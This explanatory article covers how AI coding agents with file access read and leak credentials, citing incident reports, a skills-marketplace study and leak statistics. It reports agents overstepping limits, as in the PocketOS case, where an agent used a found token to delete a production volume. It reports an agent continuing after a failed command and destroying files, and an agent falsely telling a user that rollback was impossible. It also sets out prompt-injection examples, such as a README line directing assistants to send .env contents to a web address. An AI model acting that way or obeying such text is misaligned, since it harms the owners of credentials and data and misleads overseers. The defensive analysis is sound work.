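# Protecting secrets and credentials from AI agents with file system access

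## How an AI agent comes to read a secret

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. A local agent does this on the user's own computer, where its tools open, search and change files and run commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents as the dominant kind, with millions of people using products such as Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor. People also use local agents to administer systems, analyse data and do everyday office work.

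The computers that AI agents work on also hold passwords, access keys and login tokens, many of them in ordinary text files. An agent that runs with its user's permissions can read those files, and it can do so during a harmless task, without an attacker being involved.

### From a request to the contents of a file

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. A program called a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, runs tools for the model and returns their results. The model usually runs elsewhere, on its provider's servers.

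Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to fix the failing tests for `auth.ts`. The model requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then requests the contents of two files, an edit, and another test run, and finishes with a message that the tests pass. Suppose the tests had instead failed because the program could not log in to its database. A programmer would look at the settings file that holds the database password, and the model may well request the same file. The password then travels as follows.

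1. The harness sends the model the developer's request, with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the results so far.
2. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and what to apply it to. In a session traced in *Claude Code Demystified*, a call to read a file consisted of little more than the word `Read` and a path. Nothing has touched the disk yet.
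3. The harness runs the call, in some configurations only after the user approves it. The harness is an ordinary program under the user's account, so the operating system lets it open what the user could open.
4. The harness adds the file's contents to the conversation. The text that the model receives at each step, up to a fixed maximum length, is its context window, and the password is now part of it.
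5. The harness sends that text to the model for the next step. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the password has left the computer.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows the data behind steps 2 to 5. The model asks to run `cat README.md`, a command that displays a file, and the next request to the model includes both the call and the file's text. Codex sends the whole history again with every request, so each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before. A password that enters the history is therefore sent again with every later request, unless the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a summary.

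Step 5 depends on where the model runs. Codex lets the user choose where it sends requests, including to a model on the same machine. Claude Code runs locally but sends prompts and model outputs over the network, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

The agent can read a secret without opening the settings file, because whatever a command prints also enters the context window. A test program that displays its configuration at startup therefore exposes any password in it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, found that this kind of debugging output was the most common fault in the add-on packages they examined. The agent also receives more than the line it needs. In a case reported in TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, an assistant looking for one access token sent an entire settings file, including production passwords, to an outside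 AI service.

### Secrets and credentials

A secret is a value whose worth depends on few parties knowing it. A credential is a secret that proves to a service who is making a request or what they are allowed to do. Some secrets are not credentials, such as the key that encrypts a backup. It doesn't prove identity or permission, but anyone who copies both the key and the backup can read the backup.

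Chen and colleagues sort what they found into nine kinds, down to the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. Five kinds account for most of what a developer has to look after. (An API, in the table, is the interface through which one program makes requests of another.)

| Kind | What it is for | What a copy allows |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Logs a person or program in to an account, such as a database account | Logging in, unless the service also demands a second proof |
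| API key | Identifies a program to an online service, such as a payment company | Making requests in the owner's name and at the owner's expense |
| OAuth token | Lets a program act for a user on another service, within limits the user approved | Acting within those limits until the token expires or the service cancels it |
| SSH private key | Proves to a remote server that a login comes from the right person | Logging in to every server that accepts the key, if no passphrase protects the file |
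| Signing key | Marks data as genuine, for instance the record that a visitor has logged in to a website | Forging such records and passing for another user |

Many of these are bearer credentials. Jones and Hardt (2012) define a bearer token in *RFC 6750*, the internet standard on the subject, as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. In practice, a program adds a line to its web request with the words `Authorization: Bearer` followed by the token, and the server serves the request if the token is valid. An API key generally works the same way. *Securing API Keys on Your Workstation* points out that the second factor protecting a person's login, such as a code on a phone, doesn't protect a key, because a program using the key is never asked for that factor.

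*OAuth 2.0 Proof-of-Possession*, a draft standard by Bradley, Hunt and colleagues (2019), sets out an alternative to bearer tokens in which a program must prove that it holds a key as well as present its token. SSH logins work similarly. The private key stays on the user's machine, and the user's software uses it to answer a challenge. This defeats an eavesdropper on the connection but does little against a program that can read the key file, since anyone with a copy of an unprotected private key can answer the same challenge. An unprotected SSH key on disk therefore deserves the same treatment as a bearer credential.

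### Why the secrets lie within reach

A program needs its credentials when it starts. If a developer wrote them into the source code, everyone with a copy of the code would have them, so developers put them in a separate file in the project folder. This file is conventionally named `.env` and has one name and one value per line. When the program starts, it loads these lines as environment variables, which are named values that it can look up while running and usually passes on to any other program it starts.

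Secrets build up less deliberately in the home directory. Command-line tools save logins there so that the user need not repeat them. Amazon's cloud tools, for example, use a file called `.aws/credentials`, and SSH keys sit in a folder called `.ssh`. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, keeps a history that includes any password typed as part of a command. *Securing API Keys on Your Workstation* compares the places where a key can be stored and says that most leaks start in plaintext files. It adds that people keep using these files because they work everywhere, including in automated jobs where nobody is present to approve a prompt.

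Developers take one precaution with `.env` by adding it to `.gitignore`, a list of files that Git should leave out. Git records the versions of a project and copies them to sites such as GitHub, so this keeps the passwords out of the published code. But `.gitignore` only affects Git. The `.env` file stays on the disk, where every program the user runs can read it.

*Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (The Register, 2026) describes a test in which reporters asked Claude Code to read a `.env` file in a project whose `.gitignore` listed it. Claude Code displayed the secrets and added a reminder to make sure that `.gitignore` listed the file. The reporters used version 2.1.12, and Anthropic has released many versions since, so the current one may behave differently by default. Whatever the version, a harness need not follow an ignore list unless its makers built it to.

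AI coding tools differ in how they treat `.gitignore`. In Cursor, it limits only the search index that the product builds, and a separate file called `.cursorignore` blocks the agent, according to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*. Google's Antigravity refuses to open files listed in `.gitignore` directly, but TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that researchers got its agent to print them with a terminal command. Deny rules and sandboxes are separate from `.gitignore`. Deny rules are settings meant to stop an agent from reading a file, and sandboxes are operating-system boundaries with the same purpose.

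Removing an agent's write access does not stop it from reading secrets. Anthropic warns in its security guidance that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials.

### Ambient authority and prompt injection

The agent can reach all these files because of how desktop operating systems grant access. When a program tries to open a file, the system mostly checks whether the user who started the program may open it, not what the program is for. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program inherits all the rights of the user who starts it and can open a file just by naming it. A photo viewer on a developer's laptop could in principle open the developer's SSH key. Phones are stricter, in that an app must declare in advance what it needs and the user has to grant it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) presents this rule as a model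 for agents.

An agent inherits more than files from the machine it runs on. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists credentials in environment variables among the things that an agent in the cloud inherits. A credential also gives the agent access beyond the machine. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. Even if the user wants help with only one repository (a project's stored code and its history), the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository that the user can access.

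People have run programs with ambient authority for decades without much worry. A photo viewer's code determines in advance which files it opens, but the next file an agent opens depends on the model's output. That output depends on everything in the context window, including some text from strangers.

In a prompt injection attack, an agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if they came from its user. For example, a developer downloads an open-source project and asks an agent to get it running. The project's README, the introductory file an agent naturally reads first, contains a line telling AI assistants to send the contents of `.env` to a certain web address, supposedly to verify the setup. The developer never sees the line. The harness places it in the same context window as the developer's request, and the model may treat it as one more step of the job.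 The person who wrote the line doesn't need an account on the computer or a way to break in, because the agent can already read the file and send its contents.

How often injected instructions work against current models has to be measured. Harnesses mark where text comes from. In Codex, Bolin explains, each message in the starting prompt has a role that indicates how much weight it should carry, but the model may misapply these weights, and nothing enforces them. Anthropic designs its models to resist injected instructions and still recommends further layers of defence. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) argues that better detection can reduce the risk without eliminating it, because agents act with real authority on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. The attacks have at least been demonstrated outside laboratories. Among 290 public reports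 of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues found injected instructions in project files, GitHub issues and web pages.

### Who may end up holding the secret

Once a secret is in the context window, it may reach the model provider, the agent in its later steps, or an outsider. The expected harm depends greatly on which of them gets it.

The provider receives the secret whenever the model runs on its servers. The contract determines how long the provider keeps it and whether it may be used for training. Under Anthropic's published terms for Claude Code, the company retains consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allow it to train models on their data. For business and API customers the standard period is also 30 days, and the company does not train on their material unless they opt in. Some organisations can arrange for the provider to keep nothing, but there are exceptions.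 Anthropic's *Zero data retention* allows the company to hold sessions flagged for policy violations for up to two years, and some of the company's models require retention by default. Other providers set their own terms.

When a secret that an agent reads reaches only the model provider, the disclosure is less serious than theft, because the provider has obligations to the user and no evident reason to use the secret. However, the secret is now in a record that was not meant to hold it, and the owner cannot inspect that record or be sure that it will never leak. This might matter for a key that can move customers' money, but it hardly matters for the password to a practice database that accepts connections only from the developer's own laptop.

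The agent's later steps are easier to overlook because they don't at first give the secret to anyone new. But while the secret remains in the context window, the model can copy it into a command, a test file or notes simply because it fits there. The harness also makes copies. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file in the home directory and keeps it for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* and the company's data policy. A password that was stored only in a `.env` file is then in two places, and other programs on the computer can read the second copy as easily as the first. Running the model locally keeps the secret from the provider but does not by itself prevent these copies.

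An outsider is anyone the owner never meant to have access, such as the author of an injected instruction or a stranger who looks through public code. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* describes passwords that Claude Code had saved inside approved commands and that developers then published with the rest of the project. An outsider who has a bearer credential needs no further access to the computer or the agent. The credential works from any machine that can reach the service, and the service cannot detect from the credential alone that a thief sent the request.

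## Why a copied secret cannot be taken back

Suppose an agent overwrites a project's `.env` file while trying to fix a login problem, then follows an injected instruction and sends a password it had read in the file to a stranger's web address. The owner may be able to repair the file completely by restoring an earlier copy. But the password is now also on a machine the owner doesn't control, and nothing they do to their own disk will remove it from there. The restored file even contains the same password the stranger has.

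Disclosure, in which a secret reaches a person, system or record that should not hold it, is also harder to notice than file damage. A deleted file is missing when someone next looks for it. Reading a file doesn't change its contents, so a tool that compares the project before and after the session finds no difference.

### What undo tools restore

People can reverse an agent's mistakes with version control, file system snapshots, checkpoints made by the harness, or backups. Each saves an earlier state and restores it on request. They differ in which files they cover and how recent the saved state is.

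Git can restore any version of a project that someone has saved as a commit. Zhong and colleagues point out that it tracks only selected files inside the repository, so it misses everything elsewhere on the disk and the files listed in `.gitignore`, which are often the sensitive ones. If a developer has listed a `.env` file there, Git can't restore it. Git can't be relied on to recover uncommitted work either. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code destroyed two days of work by running `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes. The saved commits are also vulnerable, because Git keeps them in an ordinary folder called `.git` that the agent can delete. In another report, an agent ran a deletion command in the wrong folder and removed `.git`, along with more than 76 commits that the developer had not yet copied to a server.

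Snapshots cover more because file systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can record the state of a whole folder tree, including ignored files and uncommitted work, regardless of which program later changes the files. However, someone has to choose the folders in advance, and a snapshot doesn't separate the agent's changes from the user's, so rolling back a whole file system may discard the user's own work. These file systems also use their own disk formats, so anyone not already using one must move their data first.

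A harness can make checkpoints by saving a file just before its own editing tool changes it. If it saves files only then, its checkpoints will miss files that a script deletes. Covering shell commands is harder because the text of a command such as `make clean` doesn't show which files it will delete. YoloFS, an experimental file system by Zhong and colleagues, avoids this problem by holding back every change until the user accepts it. Products differ in what their checkpoints include, and this may change between versions. A user can test this by having the agent delete a throwaway file with a shell command and then trying to restore it.

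Backups stored elsewhere can survive the loss of the whole disk, but they don't include changes made since the last scheduled copy. Railway's *Backups*, a documentation page from a cloud hosting company, lists daily, weekly and monthly schedules, with copies kept for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. With the daily schedule, a deletion can mean losing nearly a day's data. If nobody notices the damage for a week, every daily copy may already contain it. Backups also have to be stored where the agent can't delete them, which rules out a permanently connected external disk or a cloud account whose access token is in the home directory.

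Recovery depends on having a saved state, because reversing a list of actions may not be enough. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to revert the operation, the agent had no files left to move back.

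None of these tools can retrieve a copied key, because they all act on storage that the owner controls. They can also make a secret harder to remove. If an agent writes a password into a source file and someone commits it, deleting the line later leaves the password in the Git history and in any backup made in the meantime. Vanlightly gives the example of emailing the wrong person, which the sender cannot undo once that person has read the email.

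### How often agents lose files for good

File damage cannot always be reversed in practice. The best available figures on this come from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

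The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. They labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work. The figures below cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown.

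| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or otherwise wrote to files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

The last two recovery figures add up to the 40% that the researchers call unrecoverable. Their examples are personal data without a backup and work not yet committed to Git. In one report, an agent copied empty placeholders for 110 legal documents stored in Apple's iCloud and then deleted the originals, which, like a leak, could not be undone.

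A recent backup out of the agent's reach would have made many of these file losses recoverable, though laborious to repair. Backups can't make a leaked password secret again, so the owner has to protect it before the agent reads it.

The percentages describe only the incidents people report. Nobody knows how many agent sessions produced the 290 reports, so the study can't show how likely an agent is to damage or leak anything. It can't rank products either. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Cursor for 37, but the gap may reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The share of unrecoverable damage is probably higher in these reports than in all cases of file damage, since someone who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to write about it.

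The share of leaks could be too low or too high. Victims can't report a theft they never learn of, and the cases in which the user never noticed came from security researchers and typically involved the silent theft of credentials. But researchers look for leaks deliberately, and these figures include demonstrated attacks even if they harmed nobody. The paper also doesn't explain how it classified a leaked key that the owner then revoked.

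The recovery figures may also be unreliable, because people often post about a loss while they are still trying to reverse it, and their first account may be wrong.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. According to Crane, a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, which the company used for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

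The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Because it was a bearer token, a single web request containing it was enough to delete the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

Crane wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the deletion erased them too. The newest copy he could recover, he wrote, was three months old, and PocketOS restored it. He spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he said, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything more.

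Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that Crane announced on Sunday 26 April that the missing data had been recovered. Crane said that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed this, counting from when he and Crane made contact. By then the database had been missing for about two days. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

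In Railway's own explanation, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. So Crane was wrong about what survived, though he could hardly have known. Crane and Railway agree that the data was recovered, but Abdelwahab doesn't identify the copy that Railway used. Railway is the only source for the claim that nothing was missing, including bookings from the last hours before the deletion.

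Other customers could not count on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April asked for any snapshot from before the deletion. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), it now holds volumes deleted through the API for 48 hours too.

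A similar false alarm occurred in 2025, when an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to an investor, Jason Lemkin. According to Vanlightly, the agent told Lemkin a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and got his data back. Anyone classifying Crane's first post for a study like Zhong and colleagues' would have counted a permanent partial loss, so some of the cases in their 40% may have turned out better than the reports suggest.

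Recovering the database did not undo the exposure of the Railway token. The agent had read the token, so it had presumably sent it to the servers that ran the model. None of these accounts suggests that an outsider obtained it. If one had, the restored database would have been open to the same attack until Railway stopped accepting the token.

### What revocation achieves

Revoking a credential, which means making a service refuse it from now on, is the closest substitute for undoing a leak. The thief still has the copy but can no longer use it to gain access. This works only if some service checks the secret and lets the owner cancel it, and it does not reverse anything the thief has already done.

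Revocation works best for API keys and access tokens. The service normally looks up the key with every request, so it can refuse the key as soon as the owner cancels it. Some services instead check only a token's signature and expiry date, so a cancelled token may work until it expires. In either case, the thief keeps any data already downloaded, and the owner may have to dispute charges the thief ran up. A thief with a powerful key may also have used it to create a second key, which stays valid when the owner cancels the first. Changing a password has much the same effect as revoking a key, but many people use one password for several accounts and have to change it on all of them.

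How well an owner can contain the theft of a signing key depends on who checks the signatures. If a website signs its login records, the owner can replace the key and have the site stop accepting the old one. This invalidates the thief's forged records, but also the genuine ones, so all customers have to log in again. The damage is harder to contain when other people's computers check the signatures, as they do with signed software. A thief can sign a malicious program, and those computers will accept it until they receive notice that the key is no longer trusted. Revoking the key does not remove the program from machines where it is already installed.

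There may be no service that can revoke an encryption key. The owner can encrypt future backups with a new key, but a thief who has copied both an old backup and its key can read that backup forever. Changing the key still helps if the thief has the key but not yet the data, because the owner can re-encrypt the existing backups and delete the old versions before anyone copies them.

The private key of a cryptocurrency wallet is worse still, because nobody can cancel it. The network accepts any correctly signed payment, no matter who signed it. The owner's only remedy is to move the remaining money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. Money the thief has already moved is lost unless an exchange or a court seizes it.

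The files on a computer also contain personal data, such as medical letters, customers' addresses and private messages. Revocation doesn't help once someone has copied this data, because the information itself is valuable to an outsider and a customer's medical history can't be replaced like a password.

Owners should therefore consider whether they can cancel a secret as well as how much damage it could do. An API key for a test account, with no access to real data or money, may be an acceptable risk on a machine where an agent works, because cancelling the key prevents most of the harm from a leak. A wallet's private key can't be cancelled, so it shouldn't be kept there even if the agent is unlikely to read it.

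### Reversible execution and its limit

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) proposes building undo into the agent system itself. In its design, the language model runs in a process that cannot open files or run commands. It can only propose actions to a separate engine, which checks them and carries out those that pass. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file, or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves the file's full contents and metadata. The user can restore that state with a command. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 snapshots for up to 30 days, and the agent cannot alter them.

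Fokou calls this reversible execution and claims that no action within the system's control is truly irreversible. Fokou concedes that Chronicle cannot reverse a sent email, a published message or a request to an outside service, and recommends that a person approve such actions beforehand. Even on the machine, the engine may fail to save files before a script deletes them, because it examines the command that starts the script but not the script's contents.

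Chronicle cannot undo the reading of a secret, because reading a file doesn't change it and there is no earlier state to restore. Parallax therefore has to prevent disclosure, which it does by denying access to certain paths and by labeling data from sensitive files so that the engine can block attempts to send it out.

Fokou tested the blocking but reports no test of the rollback. In the experiment, which assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, Fokou fed 280 harmful actions directly to the engine. The engine blocked 277 of them under its default settings. This result probably overstates the engine's effectiveness, because early tests had shown that the rules did not cover `.env` files and other cases, and Fokou added the missing rules before producing the final figures.

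One of the three actions that got through deleted a file from a temporary folder, which is the kind of damage Chronicle is designed to repair. Another ran `env`, which prints the environment variables, including any passwords stored in them. The engine allowed this command because it only reads data. The third sent data to a web address that looked like a plausible validation service. A snapshot could restore the deleted file, but it could not take back anything the other two actions disclosed.

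## How a secret gets out after an agent has read it

An agent can expose a password while doing what its user asked, for instance by opening a whole settings file to find one value. Secrets also get out through program output, published code and attacks. Sometimes the agent itself does the damage by using a credential that nobody gave it.

### Opening a whole file for one value

In the settings-file leak that TechRadar reported, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an environment file containing an access token for GitLab, a site that stores code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time its full contents went to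 an outside AI service.

The assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials.

That acknowledgement did nothing to prevent a repeat. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer, the security company that found the case, says that agents don't retain rules from one session to the next. The project's instructions did persist, and they led to the file, so an assistant that starts from them will probably open it again until someone edits them. If the assistant had read only the relevant line, it would not have sent the other passwords to the AI service, but it would still have sent the GitLab token.

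NordLayer observed the sessions with its own product, AI Scout. The article recommends monitoring what agents do, so NordLayer has a commercial interest in publicising cases like this one. TechRadar names neither the affected company nor the assistant, and it doesn't report that any outsider obtained the passwords.

A small experiment, reported on Roleke's personal blog, suggests that more than one assistant behaves this way. Roleke put realistic fake secrets in the usual places in six software projects. A program placed between the agents (Codex and Claude Code) and their providers recorded everything the agents sent. When Roleke asked the agents to look around the code and help with the setup, every agent sent at least one secret from every project on every run. From one project, Canvas, they sent an average of only one of the several secrets available.

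Roleke's request practically invited the agents to read configuration files, as the blog post acknowledges, so the results can't show how often an agent would read them when asked to correct a spelling mistake. The secrets also went only to the model providers.

### What programs print

The best evidence on secrets that reach an agent through program output comes from Chen and colleagues' study of agent skills. A skill is an add-on that combines written instructions for the model with scripts the agent can run, for example to fetch web pages or manage documents. Skills run with the user's permissions, and many need a login for an outside service.

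The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a large marketplace for skills, on 12 February 2026. They drew a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills in the snapshot, then narrowed the sample in stages.

1. A keyword search looked for signs of credentials in the instructions and the code. It found none in 8,343 skills, and the researchers set those aside.
2. A closer analysis looked for instructions that tell an agent to send or store a credential, and for code that passes one to a network request, a log or a file. This left 3,156 skills.
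3. The researchers ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. Every fake carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could trace where it went. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in material that the skill would read. This flagged 1,427 skills.
4. Three of the researchers reviewed every flagged skill by hand. They judged 907 harmless, because a skill that openly says it will log in to a service has to send that service a credential.

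The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, contained 1,708 separate issues. The reviewers judged 83 of these skills malicious and attributed the issues in the other 437 to careless development. Those 437 skills had 1,371 issues of four kinds. A skill can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Where the secret ends up | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed output | Logs, debugging messages and service responses, which the harness passes to the model | 1,007 | 352 |
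| Hardcoded credentials | The skill's own files, where anyone who downloads it can read them | 249 | 107 |
| Insecure passing of credentials | Command arguments and web addresses, which other programs may see or record | 110 | 77 |
| Leftover files | Shell history, temporary files and caches | 5 | 5 |

Printed output accounts for 73.5% of the issues that came from carelessness, or 59% of all 1,708 issues. Developers had added most of the print statements to check their own work and forgotten to remove them. This does little harm when the only reader is a developer at a terminal, but in a skill the output also goes to the model. For instance, a skill for Google Workspace printed the token that gave access to the user's account and the token for obtaining new ones. After that, anyone who could get instructions to the agent could ask it for both tokens.

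Most of these leaks are less serious than they sound. Chen and colleagues count a credential as leaked when it reaches any recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs, including the context window. Of the 520 skills, 394 exposed credentials in printed output, while 68 sent them to an address an attacker controlled.

The 3.1% is an estimate for one marketplace, and it probably misses some leaks. The code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and it couldn't track a secret after a program copied it to another variable. Each test stopped after two minutes, so a skill that leaks only under unusual conditions could have passed. The study counted published skills, not installations, so it doesn't show how many people ran the faulty ones.

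Hardcoded credentials were hard to withdraw. After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. But other people had already copied the projects, and deleting a credential from the original doesn't delete it from these copies, called forks. More than 50 forks still contained the removed credentials.

### Secrets in published code

A secret in the context window can also end up in a commit. An agent writing a program that calls a payment service may put the key directly in the code and then commit the file. It may also commit a file that should have stayed private. According to Cybernews, the security company Apiiro found real secrets in Claude Code settings files published in 1,105 repositories. In 539 of those repositories, Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file.

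The most widely cited figure for this route comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells tools that detect secrets, and it scans the public commits on GitHub, which numbered about 1.94 billion in 2025. It reports that 1.5% of them contained an exposed credential, compared with 3.2% of those co-authored by Claude Code. It identified the Claude Code commits by a line in the commit record that names Claude as co-author.

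The rate of secrets in Claude Code commits peaked in August at 31 per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for commits by humans alone. By December it had fallen to 13 per 1,000, level with the human rate.

These monthly figures don't fit the annual one. If 3.2% of commits contained a secret, they averaged at least 32 secrets per 1,000 commits, more than in the worst month. GitGuardian may have counted the two differently. The finding that Claude Code commits leaked more for part of 2025 but no longer did by December seems more reliable than the exact factor of two.

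Longer commits could explain much of the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show that Claude Code was careless with secrets. From April, Claude Code commits were on average about twice as long as the others. If every line is equally likely to contain a secret, a commit twice as long will leak twice as often, whoever wrote it. It is unclear whether length also explains the later fall, because GitGuardian says in one part of its report that the lengths had evened out by the end of the year and in another that Claude Code commits were still larger.

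The kind of project probably matters too. A new application that connects a database, a payment company and a language model has several keys that could leak, while a mature library of mathematical functions may have none. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked keys for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. Leaked keys for Supabase, a database service often chosen for quick new projects, rose by 992%. If people used Claude Code disproportionately for projects like these, its commits would have leaked more keys even if the agent had handled each one as well as a human programmer. Many of the users were also new to programming and may not have known that a key doesn't belong in the code.

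Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* attributes the leaks to the pace of work rather than to any one assistant. Developers connect services and commit working prototypes before anyone has decided where the credentials should go. This explains why the total number of leaks has grown, but it explains the leak rate less convincingly, because doubling the number of commits of the same quality would double the leaks and leave the rate per commit unchanged. Speed would raise the rate only if people also checked each commit less carefully, which is plausible, but GitGuardian did not measure it.

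Some evidence suggests that the tool itself made a difference. The fall in the leak rate coincided with Anthropic's release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, and GitGuardian suggests that either the model or the way people worked with it had improved. But the users also changed. Claude Code co-authored 22 public commits in January and 2.16 million in December, so the December leak rate largely describes people who weren't in the earlier data. The human group also includes some commits written by assistants, because a commit counts as human if the assistant leaves no trace in the record.

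Separating these causes would require comparing the same developers doing similar work with and without the agent, which GitGuardian's data doesn't allow. Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the commit messages of 72% of the skills with hardcoded credentials, but they don't give the share for skills without hardcoded credentials.

GitGuardian stresses that developers decide what to commit and can override an assistant's warnings. That is a fair point about responsibility, but a developer who approves a long change without reading every line is hardly deciding to publish the key inside it. Even at a rate about the same as the human one, 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, the Claude Code commits of December alone would have published about 28,000 secrets.

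### Hostile instructions and packages

Attackers can use an agent's access in two main ways. They can plant text that the agent will read, or they can get malware onto the computer and have it use the agent.

Chen and colleagues hid hostile instructions in material, such as a web page, that a skill would process during its normal work. This exposed a credential in 237 skills that had leaked at most once in three ordinary runs. A skill counted if at least one of three attacks succeeded, so the number shows how many skills an attacker could exploit, not how often an attack would work. Exposure here includes printing the credential, which doesn't by itself deliver it to the attacker.

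The 83 malicious skills had the attack built in, so they needed no planted web page. One was presented as a tool for fetching weather forecasts, but its code read the user's credential file and sent it to an outside address. The marketplace has since removed all 83. In 16 of the 520 affected skills, malicious or not, the problem was entirely in the written instructions, so a scanner that examines only code would have missed it.

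The best-documented case of malicious software using agents is the s1ngularity attack of August 2025. It targeted Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects with about six million installations a week. *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account by Strumpflohner, explains that the attackers exploited a flaw in an automated check on Nx's GitHub repository, which let them run commands by hiding them in the title of a proposed change. They stole the token that Nx used to publish packages on npm, the main registry of JavaScript software. This token was a bearer credential, and it leaked before any user's computer was involved.

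On 26 August the attackers used the token to publish malicious versions of several Nx packages. When a developer installed one, a script searched the computer for sensitive data and tried to use AI tools already on it, such as Claude and Gemini, to help. The script then uploaded the results to a public GitHub repository, where anyone who found it could read the secrets.

Nx says the packages were available for four hours, but *s1ngularity* (Kurmi, 2025), an analysis published by the company StepSecurity, says just over five.

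Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* explains why the attackers used AI tools. Malware of this kind normally includes its own search program and a fixed list of places to look. An installed agent is already signed in and may read whatever the developer can read, and all three agents the script looked for could run without stopping for approval. Docker sells software for isolating programs, so it has an interest in the subject, but its explanation fits Nx's account. The script was already running with the developer's rights, so the agents gave it a flexible way to search but no new access.

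Independent counts of the damage differ because investigators counted different things at different times. *Malicious Nx Packages Used in Two Waves of Supply Chain Attack* reports that GitGuardian found 1,346 repositories connected with the attack and 2,349 leaked secrets, mostly GitHub tokens. According to the same article, the security company Wiz found that 90% of more than 1,000 leaked GitHub tokens still worked. In a second wave, the attackers published more than 5,500 repositories belonging to more than 400 users and organisations. Digitpatrox's *AI-powered malware hit 2,180 GitHub accounts in “s1ngularity” attack* gives Wiz's later total of 2,180 accounts and 7,200 repositories across three phases.

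These totals cover the whole attack, including secrets that the script could have found by its own search, so they don't measure what the AI tools contributed.

Later attackers have tried to stay in place longer. In *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, Sonar, which also sells security tools, describes Mini Shai-Hulud as the first real-world software-package attack designed to persist through coding-agent sessions. The malware searches for more than 80 environment variables and more than 130 file paths, including those for cloud credentials and SSH keys.

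Project settings can provide this kind of persistence. Harnesses often read settings and standing instructions from the project folder, and some settings can make the harness run a command. Someone who can change those files can influence every later session in that folder, even after the developer removes the package that made the change. A project downloaded from a stranger may contain such settings from the start.

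### Using a credential that nobody handed over

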